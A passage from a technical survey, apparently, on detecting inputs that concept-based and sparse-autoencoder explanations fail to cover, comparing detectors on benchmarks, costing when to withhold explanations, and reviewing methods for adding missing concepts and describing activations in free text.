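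On retinal scans with two eye conditions held out as unfamiliar, the method's AUROC was 0.937, compared with 0.902 for the best existing detector. Its lead was smaller on tissue slides, at 0.953 against 0.947. On pictures from inside the digestive tract, it reached 0.796, while a detector based on distance from the known classes reached 0.841. That dataset has 800 pictures per class, which Chhetri and colleagues think was too few for the SAE to learn good directions for each class. The results there also varied noticeably with the step size and the number of features.

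### Whether the concepts can explain the detector

All these detectors except OpenMax work with concepts or SAE features, so they give some account of why they rejected an input. But the concepts listed with a verdict aren't necessarily the reason for it. For example, *Transparent Anomaly Detection via Concept-based Explanations* (Rafiee Sevyeri, Sheth and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that predicts concepts but doesn't compute its anomaly score from them.

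Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, propose a way to measure whether an inventory contains enough information to explain a given detector. They turn the concept scores back into an activation with a small trained network, as Yeh and colleagues do, and run the detector on this rebuilt activation. Detection completeness is

(AUROC with the rebuilt activation − 0.5) / (AUROC with the original − 0.5)

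If a detector's AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.80, its detection completeness is 0.30 / 0.40 = 75%. A second measure, concept separability, compares the distance between the average concept scores of accepted and rejected inputs with the spread within each group. If an inventory is complete but has low separability, the detector still works, but a reader can't easily see which concepts distinguish accepted from rejected inputs.

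The experiments used a classifier for 50 kinds of animal, with pictures of places as the unfamiliar inputs. Choi and colleagues first learned concepts from familiar pictures alone, aiming only to explain the classifier.

| Detector | Concepts learned from | Completeness for the label | Completeness for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | Familiar pictures | 0.977 | 0.774 |
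| Highest softmax probability | Familiar and unfamiliar pictures | 0.984 | 0.960 |
| Score combining all logits | Familiar pictures | 0.977 | 0.671 |
| Score combining all logits | Familiar and unfamiliar pictures | 0.980 | 0.943 |

With concepts that almost fully accounted for the labels, the first detector lost 23% of its advantage over guessing and the second lost 33%. Any method that looks for unusual patterns in a concept inventory therefore risks missing evidence that the inventory may have left out. The concepts in the improved inventories were also more specific. For pictures labelled "collie", the original inventory had vaguely dog-like concepts, while the new one had "furry dog skin" and "oval dog face". Of the 100 concepts in each inventory, 44 were distinct in the original and all 100 were distinct in the new one.

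The table doesn't prove that unfamiliar pictures are necessary. Unlike the original training, the new training also rewarded accurate reconstruction of familiar activations, which may have produced part of the gain. An SAE is trained to do this from the start, so it may lose less. Choi and colleagues regard needing unfamiliar pictures as a limitation, since they can be hard to get, and the available ones may not resemble those that arrive later.

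### One input or a whole batch

The tests described so far assess one input at a time, which is what someone needs when deciding whether to believe a particular explanation. Other tests, such as Dorrell's test of feature pairs, compare a batch of new inputs with a batch of familiar ones. A batch can reveal a change too small to detect in any single input. If a detector flags 5% of familiar inputs, it should flag about 50 in a familiar batch of 1,000. Ninety flags in a new batch of that size would be strong evidence of a change, although many of the flagged inputs would still be ordinary. But a single spacesuit among 1,000 photographs would add at most one flag, which is too few to notice.

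*Failing Conceptually* introduces a batch test for CBMs. Wijaya, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021), in *Failing Conceptually*, predict the concepts for both batches and run a statistical test on each concept. They report a shift if at least one concept differs, and rank the concepts by

share of concept i = test statistic for concept i / sum of all the test statistics

The concept test was tried on pictures of simple shapes, in batches of 10 to 10,000. When the task was to name the shape, changing the shapes' size left the predicted labels the same, so a test on those labels alone missed the change at every batch size. The concept test detected the change and ranked "size" first among the concepts.

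The shares always add up to 100%, so the ranking attributes the change to listed concepts even when an unlisted one has changed. If all the new pictures had a striped background that disturbed the "size" detector, the change would be attributed to size. The test also checks each concept separately, so it could miss a change in which tyres and leaves started to appear together but became no more common.

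Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, compare explanations of a model's predictions on a familiar batch of tabular data and a new one. They use Shapley values, which divide each prediction among the model's input features, and train a classifier to tell the two sets of values apart. If the classifier does no better than guessing, they conclude that the model is treating the new data as it treated the old.

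In one experiment, a model had learned to multiply two numbers. The numbers were unrelated in the old data and slightly correlated in the new data. Tests on each number separately detected no change, even with 50,000 samples (p = 0.33 and 0.60), but tests on the explanations did, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷. The explanations changed because, in a product, the contribution of each number depends on the other.

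The result would not hold for every model. If a model adds its inputs, the simplest way of computing contributions makes each one depend on a single input, so a new correlation between inputs leaves each contribution's distribution unchanged. Mougan and colleagues use a linear classifier, which responds to changes in average contributions but can miss changes in how the contributions vary together. A more flexible classifier could detect those too. The same method would work on concept attributions, with the advantage of ignoring changes that don't affect the model's output. But those changes also matter to someone checking whether the inventory still suits the data.

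### New categories with a familiar pattern

Every test in this section can fail when a new category consists of familiar parts in a familiar combination. Bendale and Boult acknowledge that OpenMax will probably not reject a close variant of a known class, such as an unknown species of shark, because the variant activates the same related classes. In Choi and colleagues' experiment, a detector accepted a picture from the places dataset as a collie because the picture scored as high on "furry dog skin" as real collies do. The picture did contain such fur, so the explanation was accurate about that concept, but nothing in the concept pattern showed that the label was wrong.

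Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, distinguish between far and near inputs. Far inputs, such as textures or unrelated objects, largely fail to activate the features of their predicted class. Near inputs, which resemble a known class, activate those features much as real members of that class do. A score based on missing features therefore detects far inputs well but near ones poorly.

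Their remedy, PLUS, looks for smaller deviations inside the pattern. For each class, it takes the 16 SAE features that are most active on average and measures where an activation lies along their directions. It then compares the deviation from the class average with how much the class normally varies:

z = (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)

The vector a holds the input's 16 coordinates, μ is the class average, and Σ holds the class's variances and correlations. Suppose there are only two uncorrelated directions, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A deviation of 1 along the first adds 1²/2² = 0.25 to z, while the same deviation along the second adds 1²/0.5² = 4. A small deviation therefore adds a lot to z if members of the class vary very little in that direction. Because Σ includes correlations, z can also be large when each coordinate is typical but the combination is rare.

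PLUS adds z, at a fixed weight, to the score of an existing detector. Shin and Kim tried it with 18 detectors on seven networks, and it improved detection of near inputs in all 126 combinations. With a strong distance-based detector on ResNet50, the AUROC rose from 0.747 to 0.782. The gain disappeared when they replaced the 16 features with random directions, and almost disappeared when all classes shared the same Σ. So the improvement came from modeling how each class varies along its own features. The SAE isn't essential, since principal components for each class did slightly better on two of the three main networks and worse on ResNet50. Shin and Kim don't claim that people can interpret the features, so a high z flags an input as unusual but doesn't show what is unusual about it.

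The score is weak on textures, which deviate little within these 16 directions. ViM's residual is large for textures, so each kind of signal can detect inputs the other misses. But the gain on near inputs is small compared with the remaining errors. SSB-hard is a set of new classes chosen to resemble those in ImageNet. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar pictures, the best distance-based detector with PLUS on a vision transformer still accepted 82% of the SSB-hard pictures, compared with 84% without PLUS.

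## Deciding when to withhold an explanation

A detector gives each input a score, such as the size of its residual or its similarity to a class average. Someone has to set a threshold and decide what to do with inputs that fail it before the score can change what a reader sees. Both decisions depend on how common new inputs are and how much harm a misleading explanation does, which detector benchmarks don't measure.

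### AUROC and FPR95

Researchers usually compare detectors by two numbers, both given as percentages in this section. One is AUROC, the chance that a familiar input scores higher than a new one. Suppose three familiar pictures score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two new ones score 0.7 and 0.3. The familiar picture scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (all but 0.6 and 0.7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%.

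AUROC covers all thresholds, but a working system uses only one. FPR95 is the share of new inputs that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. FPR stands for "false positive rate", where a positive is an input that the detector accepts as familiar. Lower is better, and a detector that guessed at random would have an FPR95 of 95%.

### Eight detectors on two networks

In July 2026, Karmacharya and colleagues compared SAID, their detector based on SAE features, with seven others. They tested the detectors on two ImageNet classifiers, a vision transformer (ViT) and ResNet-50, using eight sets of new images. The hardest set is SSB-hard, which contains close relatives of ImageNet classes. The easier sets include handwritten digits, clothing and medical images. The table gives AUROC followed by FPR95 for five of the detectors. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far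 an activation lies from the nearest class average, relative to how much activations normally vary in that direction.

| Detector | ViT, average | ViT, SSB-hard | ResNet-50, average | ResNet-50, SSB-hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAID | 92.4 / 26.4 | 72.6 / 83.8 | 89.6 / 30.5 | 64.3 / 84.4 |
| ViM | 89.3 / 36.0 | 70.7 / 89.6 | 89.3 / 29.3 | 65.2 / 80.9 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 89.4 / 35.2 | 71.3 / 84.0 | 74.0 / 57.8 | 46.9 / 92.9 |
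| Nearest neighbours | 87.4 / 37.1 | 64.9 / 87.3 | 87.2 / 34.1 | 56.4 / 88.3 |
| Largest logit | 75.3 / 87.6 | 64.2 / 91.5 | 87.2 / 40.3 | 72.5 / 76.2 |

SAID has the best average on the ViT, but on SSB-hard it accepts 83.8% of the new images, 11 points better than guessing. The averages also depend on how many easy collections the benchmark includes. Without the digits, clothing and medical images, SAID's lead in AUROC over the next-best detector on the ViT shrinks from 3.0 points to 1.4. On ResNet-50, removing those images puts the largest logit slightly ahead of SAID, at 84.3% against 84.0%.

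Which score works better depends on the network. Mahalanobis distance beats the largest logit by 14 points on the ViT but loses to it by 13 on ResNet-50. Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis (2022) gives a reason to expect the largest logit to do well, and Wang and colleagues, comparing OOD detection with open-set recognition, found that it and a similar score tended to perform best. But their small-scale tests used ResNet-18, which is in the same family as ResNet-50. On the ViT, the largest logit accepts 99% of handwritten digits as familiar.

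Mahalanobis distance performs poorly on ResNet-50, probably in part because it includes directions unrelated to novelty. A variant designed to discount these directions has an average AUROC of 85.6% on ResNet-50, compared with 74.0% for the original.

The two measures can also rank detectors differently. For the ViT on SSB-hard, ViM has a higher AUROC than the nearest-neighbour detector but accepts more new images at the 95% threshold. Anyone choosing a detector should therefore test it on their own network, at the threshold they intend to use. They can do this by leaving a few known classes out of the training data and checking whether the detector flags images of those classes.

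### When new inputs are rare

Neither measure accounts for how often new inputs arrive. Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, of which 2% are new, and its threshold keeps 95% of familiar ones. It raises 490 false alarms among the 9,800 familiar inputs, however well it detects new ones.

| | New inputs like SSB-hard (FPR95 83.8%) | New inputs like handwritten digits (FPR95 3.5%) |
|---|---|---|
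| New inputs flagged, out of 200 | 32 | 193 |
| False alarms | 490 | 490 |
| Share of flagged inputs that are new | 6% | 28% |
| Share of accepted inputs that are new | 1.8% | 0.08% |

With digits, an input that passes the test is almost certainly familiar, but with close categories, passing lowers the chance that an input is new only from 2% to 1.8%.

Even a perfect FPR95 of zero would leave 490 false alarms and 200 correct ones. A looser threshold that kept 99% of familiar inputs would cut the false alarms to 98, but it would also miss more new inputs, and FPR95 doesn't measure how many. If 20% of the inputs were new instead of 2%, 45% of the flags on close categories would be correct. The same detector can therefore be useful when many new inputs are arriving but a nuisance the rest of the time.

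### Close categories and plausible explanations

Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues measured how detection of new categories changes with their distance from known ones (*From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, 2024). They trained one network on 745 bird species and another on 1,501 insect species, then tested the networks on other species, grouped by how closely each was related to a known one. They trained from scratch because a network already trained on ImageNet might have seen some of the "new" species.

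New species from the same genus as a known one were the hardest to detect, with an AUROC of 68.0% for birds and 75.3% for insects. Lang and colleagues use the term "familiarity trap" for cases where the network recognises features that a new species shares with a known one and confidently assigns it the known species' label. Detection was generally better for more distantly related species, but plants and fungi were harder to detect than other distant groups, perhaps because plants often appear in the background of bird and insect photographs.

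The shared features that cause the detector to miss an unfamiliar input also make the explanation convincing. Lang and colleagues mention apps that distinguish poisonous mushrooms from edible ones that look similar. Such an app might label a poisonous species outside its known classes as an edible relative because it has a "brown cap" and a "ring on the stem". Both concepts are present, so someone who checks the explanation against the mushroom will find nothing wrong with it. The concept that would distinguish the two species, perhaps gill colour, is missing from the inventory.

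The reader is a poor backup for the detector because the two tend to miss the same inputs. Both are likely to notice an obvious mismatch, such as a handwritten digit that gets the explanation "spiders on a spider web".

Training can reduce the problem slightly. Lang and colleagues penalised the network for learning features that identify a bird's genus, family or order, which pushed it towards features specific to each species. This raised the AUROC for the closest birds from 68.0% to 69.9% but made distant categories harder to detect. The penalty might also affect the explanations, since a concept such as "hooked beak" usually describes a group of related species.

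An attacker can also fool such detectors by altering an image to raise or lower its familiarity score, as *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues, 2023) shows.

### A new input is not the same as a wrong explanation

The main objection to using these detectors is that the benchmarks test how well they identify new inputs, while the reader needs to know whether the explanation is wrong. A familiar picture of empty sky can wrongly score high for "wings" if the concept detector has learned to respond to blue, and a photograph of an unknown breed of dog can get a correct explanation that lists fur and a snout.

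Li and colleagues make a similar criticism of OOD detection in general. Logit-based detectors measure the network's uncertainty about which known label to assign, and that uncertainty can be as high for a familiar image as for a new one. Many ImageNet photographs, for example, show objects from several classes. When Li and colleagues tested whether detectors could distinguish such photographs from images of new classes, the AUROC was only about 60%. A concept inventory might still describe every object in those photographs well.

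Their example from language shows the opposite problem. A model called BART had learned from one dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On a second dataset, SNLI, the detectors accepted over 95% of the sentence pairs as familiar. This is a complete failure by the usual standard, even though SNLI has the same task and the same three answers. Accepting a pair therefore does harm only if the model then gets it wrong.

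Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, tested how much a perfect detector of new inputs would help. They simulated one with the true labels for "familiar" and "new", then counted how many of the classifier's errors it caught. In the tests with new classes, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the errors, all on familiar pictures.

That share would be far larger if new inputs were rare. One of their classifiers was 93.7% accurate on familiar pictures, so it would make about 617 errors on the 9,800 familiar inputs in the earlier example. A perfect detector of new inputs would catch all 200 of them but miss those 617 errors, about three-quarters of the total.

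A perfect detector of new inputs would also reject some correct answers. When Guérin and colleagues doubled the brightness of the test pictures, the classifier still labelled 80% of them correctly, but a detector that counted brightened pictures as new would have rejected them all. Guérin and colleagues recommend judging a detector by the classifier errors it catches.

These experiments concern wrong labels, which are easier to count than wrong explanations because the dataset contains the correct labels. An explanation can be wrong either by misdescribing what the network computed or by naming things that aren't in the input. The mushroom explanation does neither, since the network did rely on the cap and the ring, but it still misleads because it gives the reader a reason to trust a wrong label.

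### Scoring the explanation

*Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) trains a detector to predict whether an explanation is good. The method, REX, withholds both the prediction and the explanation if the predicted quality is too low. The explanations assign importance to input features instead of concepts. REX receives those importance values and measurements of faithfulness and stability. Faithfulness tests whether the features marked as important determine the prediction, and stability tests whether the explanation method could also have produced a conflicting explanation.

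In the main study, a model estimated the chance that a football shot would lead to a goal, and five people rated each of 1,050 explanations. AUROC is the chance that a good explanation gets a higher score than a bad one. It was 64% for REX, 46% for the model's confidence, and 39% for the familiarity of the input. The 39% means that people tended to prefer the explanations of more unusual shots.

This is good evidence that a novelty score can't be used to measure explanation quality on ordinary inputs. It doesn't show that novelty is useless for new kinds of input, because every example was a normal shot from top-level football. The ratings also measured how much people agreed with an explanation, and most people would probably agree with the one for the mushroom.

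REX did much better on five datasets with simulated ratings, where its AUROC ranged from 67% to 99%. These figures are high partly because an explanation counted as good only if it also passed thresholds on faithfulness and stability, and REX was given those same measurements. On one of the five, a sleep dataset, the model's confidence had an AUROC of 24%, so more confident predictions tended to have worse explanations.

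For a concept-based method, the closest equivalent to faithfulness is the output test, which replaces the activation with its reconstruction. Checking the concept labels against the picture, as Karmacharya and colleagues did, can reveal concepts that aren't in the input. The mushroom's explanation could pass both tests, so a novelty score is still useful. A developer could feed all three into a detector like REX, with expert ratings that also record whether the explanation left out something important.

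Before fitting one of their detectors, Guérin and colleagues removed the training examples that the classifier got wrong. This raised the share of errors the detector caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision. The improvement should carry over to explanations, so someone setting a threshold for them could leave out familiar inputs whose explanations are known to be bad.

Sometimes a better explanation is available but takes longer to compute. In *Selective Explanations*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024) start with a small network that estimates feature importance in a single step. To find inputs where its estimates are poor, they train several copies from different random starting points and measure how much the copies' estimates differ. Where they differ most, a slower method produces a second explanation, and the user gets a weighted average of the two. In one restaurant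 review, the quick explanation missed the phrase "not amazing", which the combined explanation recovered.

The same check could reveal unstable concept scores, for example by comparing SAEs trained from different starting points. But running more computation on the same set of concepts can't add a missing one.

### Three possible outputs

When an input appears to be a misfit, a system can explain it as usual, explain it and show the unexplained share, or withhold the explanation. For input A in the toy layer, with class weights of (2, 1, 0.5), the usual explanation would be "dirt 80%, ski pants 20%". With the unexplained share included, it becomes "dirt 44%, ski pants 11%, unexplained 44%". To judge whether 44% is high, a reader would also need to know the unexplained share for typical inputs.

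The best choice depends on p, the probability that the explanation is misleading, and on how much staff time each outcome takes. Suppose a misleading explanation wastes 200 minutes, but only 80 if the reader has seen the unexplained share and is more cautious as a result. Reading that share takes a minute, and withholding the explanation means an expert spends 10 minutes on the case.

| Output | Expected cost in minutes |
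|---|---|
| Explain | 200p |
| Explain and show the unexplained share | 1 + 80p |
| Withhold | 10 |

Explaining as usual is best if p is below 0.8%, showing the unexplained share is best if p is between 0.8% and 11%, and withholding the explanation is best if p is above 11%.

In the earlier example, assume that the explanation misleads for every new input and no familiar one. With digits, the detector is useful because accepted inputs (0.08%) get an ordinary explanation and flagged ones (28%) get none. With close categories, accepted inputs (1.8%) and flagged ones (6%) both fall in the middle range. The detector would make no difference there, since the system would show the unexplained share for all of them.

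The 80-minute figure assumes that the unexplained share alerts the reader. For a close category, the share may look normal because the known concepts absorb most of the new content, and a normal share could make a misleading explanation more convincing. If showing the share has no benefit, the choice is between explaining and withholding, and the cut-off is 5%. Flagged inputs from close categories would then barely qualify for withholding. The system would withhold 490 sound explanations to stop 32 misleading ones, and would still show another 168 misleading ones.

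In practice, the harm from a mistake is rarely so easy to quantify, but some cases are clear. Ordinary explanations make sense where mistakes do little harm and are easy to spot, as when someone is sorting holiday photographs. An engineer looking for faults in a classifier would want to see the unexplained share, because a large one shows where to look next. The mushroom app should withhold its explanation at the slightest doubt, because a mistake could be fatal and the user has little chance of noticing it.

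If the input belongs to a new category, the app should withhold the label as well as the explanation. The label is certainly wrong, and without the explanation the user would have less information for questioning it. Withholding only the explanation is more sensible when the label may well be right but the concept inventory doesn't suit the input, as with a sketch of a police van.

When the system withholds an explanation, someone has to review the input instead, and that person's time is limited. Stradiotti and colleagues suggest setting the threshold by the number of cases that people can handle. If experts can review 300 of the 10,000 inputs, the system should withhold the 300 explanations most likely to mislead, even if some of the others are doubtful.

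A refusal can come with a reason. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) does this for simple linear classifiers that decline to answer when their score falls between two limits. Its method finds the smallest set of feature values that guarantees a refusal regardless of the other values. These classifiers refuse borderline cases rather than new kinds of input, and the reasons use only features the classifier already has. When a concept is missing, a more useful message would give the size of the unexplained part and mark its location in the image. The system should also store the activations of the inputs it refuses, because a developer will need examples of the concepts missing from its inventory.

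## Adding missing concepts to the inventory

Once a system has stored the activations of inputs that it explained badly, a developer can use them to extend the inventory. Most methods for this follow the same steps:

1. Gather activations that the inventory explains poorly.
2. Look for something they share, such as a direction or a cluster.
3. Name it.
4. Check that it affects the network's output.
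5. Recompute the thresholds and the typical concept patterns with the new entry included.

When new inputs are rare, most of the inputs flagged in the first step are false alarms, meaning familiar inputs. The second step helps separate the new inputs from these, because new inputs of one kind should leave similar residuals, while false alarms have mixed causes. The second step fails if the network has no consistent representation of the new kind of input, as may be the case for rangoli.

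In the toy layer, suppose the store holds many inputs like A, whose residuals all point along the third unit. If we add a new concept in that direction, A scores 1 on "dirt", 0.5 on "ski pants" and 4 on the new concept, with no residual. If the class weights are (2, 1, 0.5), the new concept explains the 44% of the logit that was previously unexplained. If they are (2, 1, 0), the new concept is present in A but contributes nothing to this class's logit.

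The residual doesn't always point in the direction of the missing concept. The spacesuit with activation (0, 2, 2) scored 2 on "ski pants" and left a residual of (0, 0, 2). If the developer adds the residual's direction as "spacesuit", the explanation will list both "spacesuit" and "ski pants". If the developer instead uses the direction of the whole activation, (0, 0.71, 0.71), the best fit is 2.83 for "spacesuit" and zero for "ski pants". So residuals are good for finding inputs that don't fit the inventory, but full activations are better for defining the new entry. The developer also needs activations from similar inputs that lack the new concept, or the entry may include whatever usually appears beside it.

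### A second sparse autoencoder for the residual

Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, add many concepts at once for a new subject or language. They freeze an existing SAE and run it on text from the new domain. A second, smaller SAE receives the same activation h but learns to predict the first one's residual:

loss = ‖r − r̂‖² + sparsity penalty

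Here r̂ is the second SAE's output. In use, the two SAEs' outputs are added. The second SAE's output has no constant term, so it adds nothing when none of its features is active.

For a layer of the language model Qwen2.5-7B, the second SAE had 1,024 features, with about five of them active at a time. The table shows the percentage of variance explained, alongside the percentage after retraining the whole original SAE on the new domain. The original SAE explained 71.9% of the variance on general web text.

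| New domain | Original SAE | With second SAE | Fully retrained | General text, with second SAE | General text, fully retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 57.1 | 71.6 | 83.7 | 71.7 | 44.8 |
| Russian | 45.5 | 72.5 | 82.9 | 71.9 | 51.7 |
| UN debates | 69.3 | 77.4 | 85.0 | 71.9 | 51.5 |

Full retraining explains the new domain best but makes the SAE far worse on general text. Adding a second SAE barely affects performance on general text, provided it has enough training data. With fewer than 100 million tokens, it could reduce the variance explained on general text by up to 31%. The new features also affected the model's output. When the researchers replaced the model's activations with SAE reconstructions, its prediction error on Russian text was 4.72 with the original SAE alone and 2.06 with both.

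Training on the residual may not be essential. Koriagin and colleagues also added 1,024 new features directly to the original dictionary and trained only those. This worked as well as residual training on UN debates and slightly better on chemistry and Russian. But it needed more active features (71 instead of 62 for Russian) and explained up to about one percentage point less on general text.

Some of the new features are clearly absent from the old dictionary. For example, the old features closest in direction to the new feature "oxygen in chemical contexts" were numerical thresholds, names of people and phrases about risk. But the first SAE is frozen, so it still activates the same features on every input. If "islands and beaches" is active on indented code, a second SAE trained on code can add a feature for indentation, but "islands and beaches" will stay in the explanation unless someone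 relabels it or hides it for code.

The thresholds also need to change. Before the extension, 54.5% of the variance in Russian text was unexplained, compared with 28.1% for general text. Afterwards the Russian figure was 27.5%, so ordinary Russian no longer stands out as poorly explained. A threshold based on the old Russian residuals would now be much too loose to reveal anything new in a Russian text.

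### From unnamed vectors to words

A CBM can be extended in a similar way, but each new entry needs a name that a person can read. Shang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models*, start with a CBM built on CLIP, a network that places images and phrases in a shared space, so that the direction of a phrase can serve as a concept vector. They then proceed as follows:

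1. Train the classifier on the listed concepts.
2. Add a few unnamed vectors and train them to correct the classifier's mistakes, leaving the weights of the listed concepts unchanged.
3. Remove one unnamed vector and put a new, trainable one among the listed concepts.
4. Train the new vector both to improve the classification and to lie close to words in a large candidate list of nouns and adjectives. The closest words supply its name.
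5. Repeat until no unnamed vectors are left.

The unnamed vectors show how much the concept inventory is missing, and the later steps try to put the missing concepts into words. Accuracy on one dataset's fruit pictures rose from 43.6% to 66.2%. The new concepts included "rough", which helped separate hawthorns from peaches, and "nectar", which separated honeybees from dragonflies in the animal pictures.

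The method can also match a vector to the wrong word. Nectar is hardly visible in a photograph of a bee, so the "nectar" vector may respond to flowers or to the bee itself. Training rewards a vector for improving the classification and for lying near some word, but neither reward requires the word to describe what is in the picture.

For bird species, the score rose only from 59.9% to 62.4%, while a classifier on the original CLIP activations reached 72.1%. Shang and colleagues suggest that common words cannot easily express the subtle differences between such classes, and that specialised candidate lists would help. The method also needs class labels, so it finds missing concepts for known classes, not concepts that would describe an object from a new class.

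### Clustering what a model already encodes

The extra information in a concept embedding model's vectors caused leakage poisoning on noisy images. However, *Train it, Extend it, Retrain it* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2024) uses this information as a source of new concepts, with a method called Concept Excavation.

For each listed concept, one method separates the training examples in which the model predicts the concept from those in which it doesn't, and clusters the vectors within each group. It chooses the group with the clearest clusters and treats its largest cluster as examples of a new concept. The examples farthest from that cluster are labeled as not having the concept, and the 70% of the group in between are labeled as unsure. If the new labels nearly duplicate an existing concept, the method tries again. Otherwise it trains a new model from scratch with the extra concept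 and repeats the process.

The method found ten new concepts on each of four datasets, and the retrained models usually predicted them well. Accuracy on the main task hardly changed for three datasets but fell by 10% for the fourth, which consists of animal photographs. Processing that dataset also took about 14 hours.

The names were less reliable than the predictions. The researchers named each cluster after the best match among concepts they had held back. In a task with pairs of handwritten digits, one cluster matched "the second digit is one", but surprisingly few of its examples had zero as the first digit, so the model had learned a narrower concept than the name describes. Correcting discovered concepts by hand barely improved the final predictions and sometimes made them worse, while correcting the original concepts helped. This may be because the discovered labels are inexact, as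 Hill and colleagues suspect.

A developer can use such a correction to check a new concept before adding it to the inventory. If setting "second digit is one" to its true value doesn't improve the answer, the name, the direction or both are probably wrong. In a network without a bottleneck, the developer can remove the new concept's part of the activation and compare the change in output with the change from removing an equally large part along a random direction.

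### Finding new objects through shared parts

The methods so far assume that someone has already collected the misfits. In a photograph with several objects, the new one first has to be found. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the Unknown*, present an object detector, IPOW, that marks unknown objects separately and can learn them as classes once people have labelled them. It splits the activation for each region of a picture into three parts:

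- Class-specific concepts separate known classes from each other, as "two legs" and "four legs" separate people from cats.
- Shared concepts, such as "wheels", occur in several known classes. A language model proposes 100 of them, and the detector learns 50 more, without names, from what those 100 fail to reconstruct.
- Background concepts are the main directions of variation in regions without objects. A region that they reconstruct badly probably contains an object.

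A horse can pass for a cat on the class-specific concepts because it has four legs. The detector therefore checks whether the region has all the shared concepts that cats should have:

known score = class probability × (product of the class's shared concept scores)^(η/n)

unknown score = larger of the shared and background scores × (1 − highest known score)

Here n is the number of shared concepts for that class, and η sets the strength of the correction. Suppose η is 1 and a horse has a predicted probability of 0.9 of being a cat, but scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 on the three shared concepts for cats. Its known score falls to 0.39. If the larger of its shared and background scores is 0.9, its unknown score is 0.55. With the other values unchanged, a real cat that scores 0.9 on all three concepts would have a known score of 0.81 and an unknown score of 0.17.

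On the first stage of a standard benchmark, IPOW found 50.1% of the unknown objects, compared with 42.9% for the best earlier method. Adding the shared concepts had the largest effect, raising the share found from 23% to 45%. The correction for incomplete concepts cut the number of unknown objects labelled as known ones from 6,264 to 3,648. When the unknown classes came from different broad groups than the known ones, IPOW found only 34.7% of the unknown objects, presumably because these classes shared fewer parts with the known ones.

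Given a horse, the detector can in effect output "unknown object with four legs", which is more accurate than "cat". But Lv and colleagues deliberately leave out whatever distinguishes a horse from other unknown animals. People still have to name the candidates the detector supplies for the inventory and decide what sets them apart.

### The namer's own inventory

Developers often let another model choose the names. Shang and colleagues use CLIP to relate vectors to words, and Karmacharya and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write the feature labels in their test. The naming model has its own inventory of concepts it can recognise and put into words. A concept missing from the first inventory because it is rare or recent may well be missing from the second for the same reason.

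*What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures these gaps for 37 CLIP-style models. Its benchmark, OODConceptBench, has 560 concept phrases in seven categories. A model counts as recognising a concept in a picture if the similarity between the picture and the concept phrase exceeds that model's threshold. Only 5% of 2,000 ordinary pictures exceed the threshold for even one phrase. The table shows the percentage of pictures in which models released in 2025 recognised the concept.

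| Category | All pictures | Harder pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained objects and textures | 59.5 | 28.2 |
| Cultural concepts | 66.2 | 38.5 |
| Concepts that change with time | 54.2 | 43.8 |
| Unusual environments | 72.9 | 50.8 |
| Unusual viewpoint or scale | 69.8 | 57.2 |
| Text that conflicts with the picture | 84.2 | 62.8 |
| Synthetic or fictional things | 94.1 | 86.0 |

The weakness on fine-grained concepts fits the small gain that Shang and colleagues found for birds. Newer models weren't reliably better. Average recognition on the harder pictures was 48.4% for models from 2022, 41.1% for 2023 and 52.4% for 2025. For cultural concepts in the full set, it was 77.8% for models from 2021 and 66.2% for 2025.

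These figures probably exaggerate the problem somewhat. Luo and colleagues chose the harder pictures because an older CLIP model matched them poorly to their phrases, and they kept some noisy web search results, so a few pictures may not show the intended concept. The 2025 group contains four versions of a single model, too few to show a trend. The benchmark also doesn't cover large conversational models such as GPT-5.5, which may recognise many more of the concepts. Still, a developer who uses a CLIP-style model to name misfits should expect it to do worst on specialised, local and recent things, which are likely to be common among the misfits.

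### Descriptions in free text

Another way to avoid a fixed list of concepts is to describe the activation in ordinary sentences. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) used about a million training examples. Someone could ask such an oracle what an unfamiliar input contains without choosing the possible answers in advance.

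An activation oracle's answers can be hard to judge. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that they are plain sentences with no indication of how certain the oracle is. It also cites a safety test in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes a concept's presence in an activation from the oracle's ability to put it into words, so an oracle's failure to mention a concept is not good evidence that the concept is absent.

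Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train natural language autoencoders (NLAs) without such questions and answers. In an NLA, one language model turns an activation into a short description, and a second turns the description back into an activation. Both first learn from summaries of the text that produced the activations. The first model is then rewarded when the second can closely rebuild the activation from the description. The NLAs explained 60–80% of the variance in activations.

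NLAs can reveal concepts that nobody would have thought to list. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one such case, the NLA's descriptions suggested, well before the answer began, that the model was representing the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers then found training examples that paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language.

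But many of the details are invented. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) split the descriptions from four published NLAs into single claims and compared each with the source text. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. One text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but an NLA that the researchers trained themselves produced "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell". These names would mislead a reader about the singer. An unsupported claim isn't necessarily wrong about the network, though, because the network may be preparing to output a word that hasn't appeared yet.

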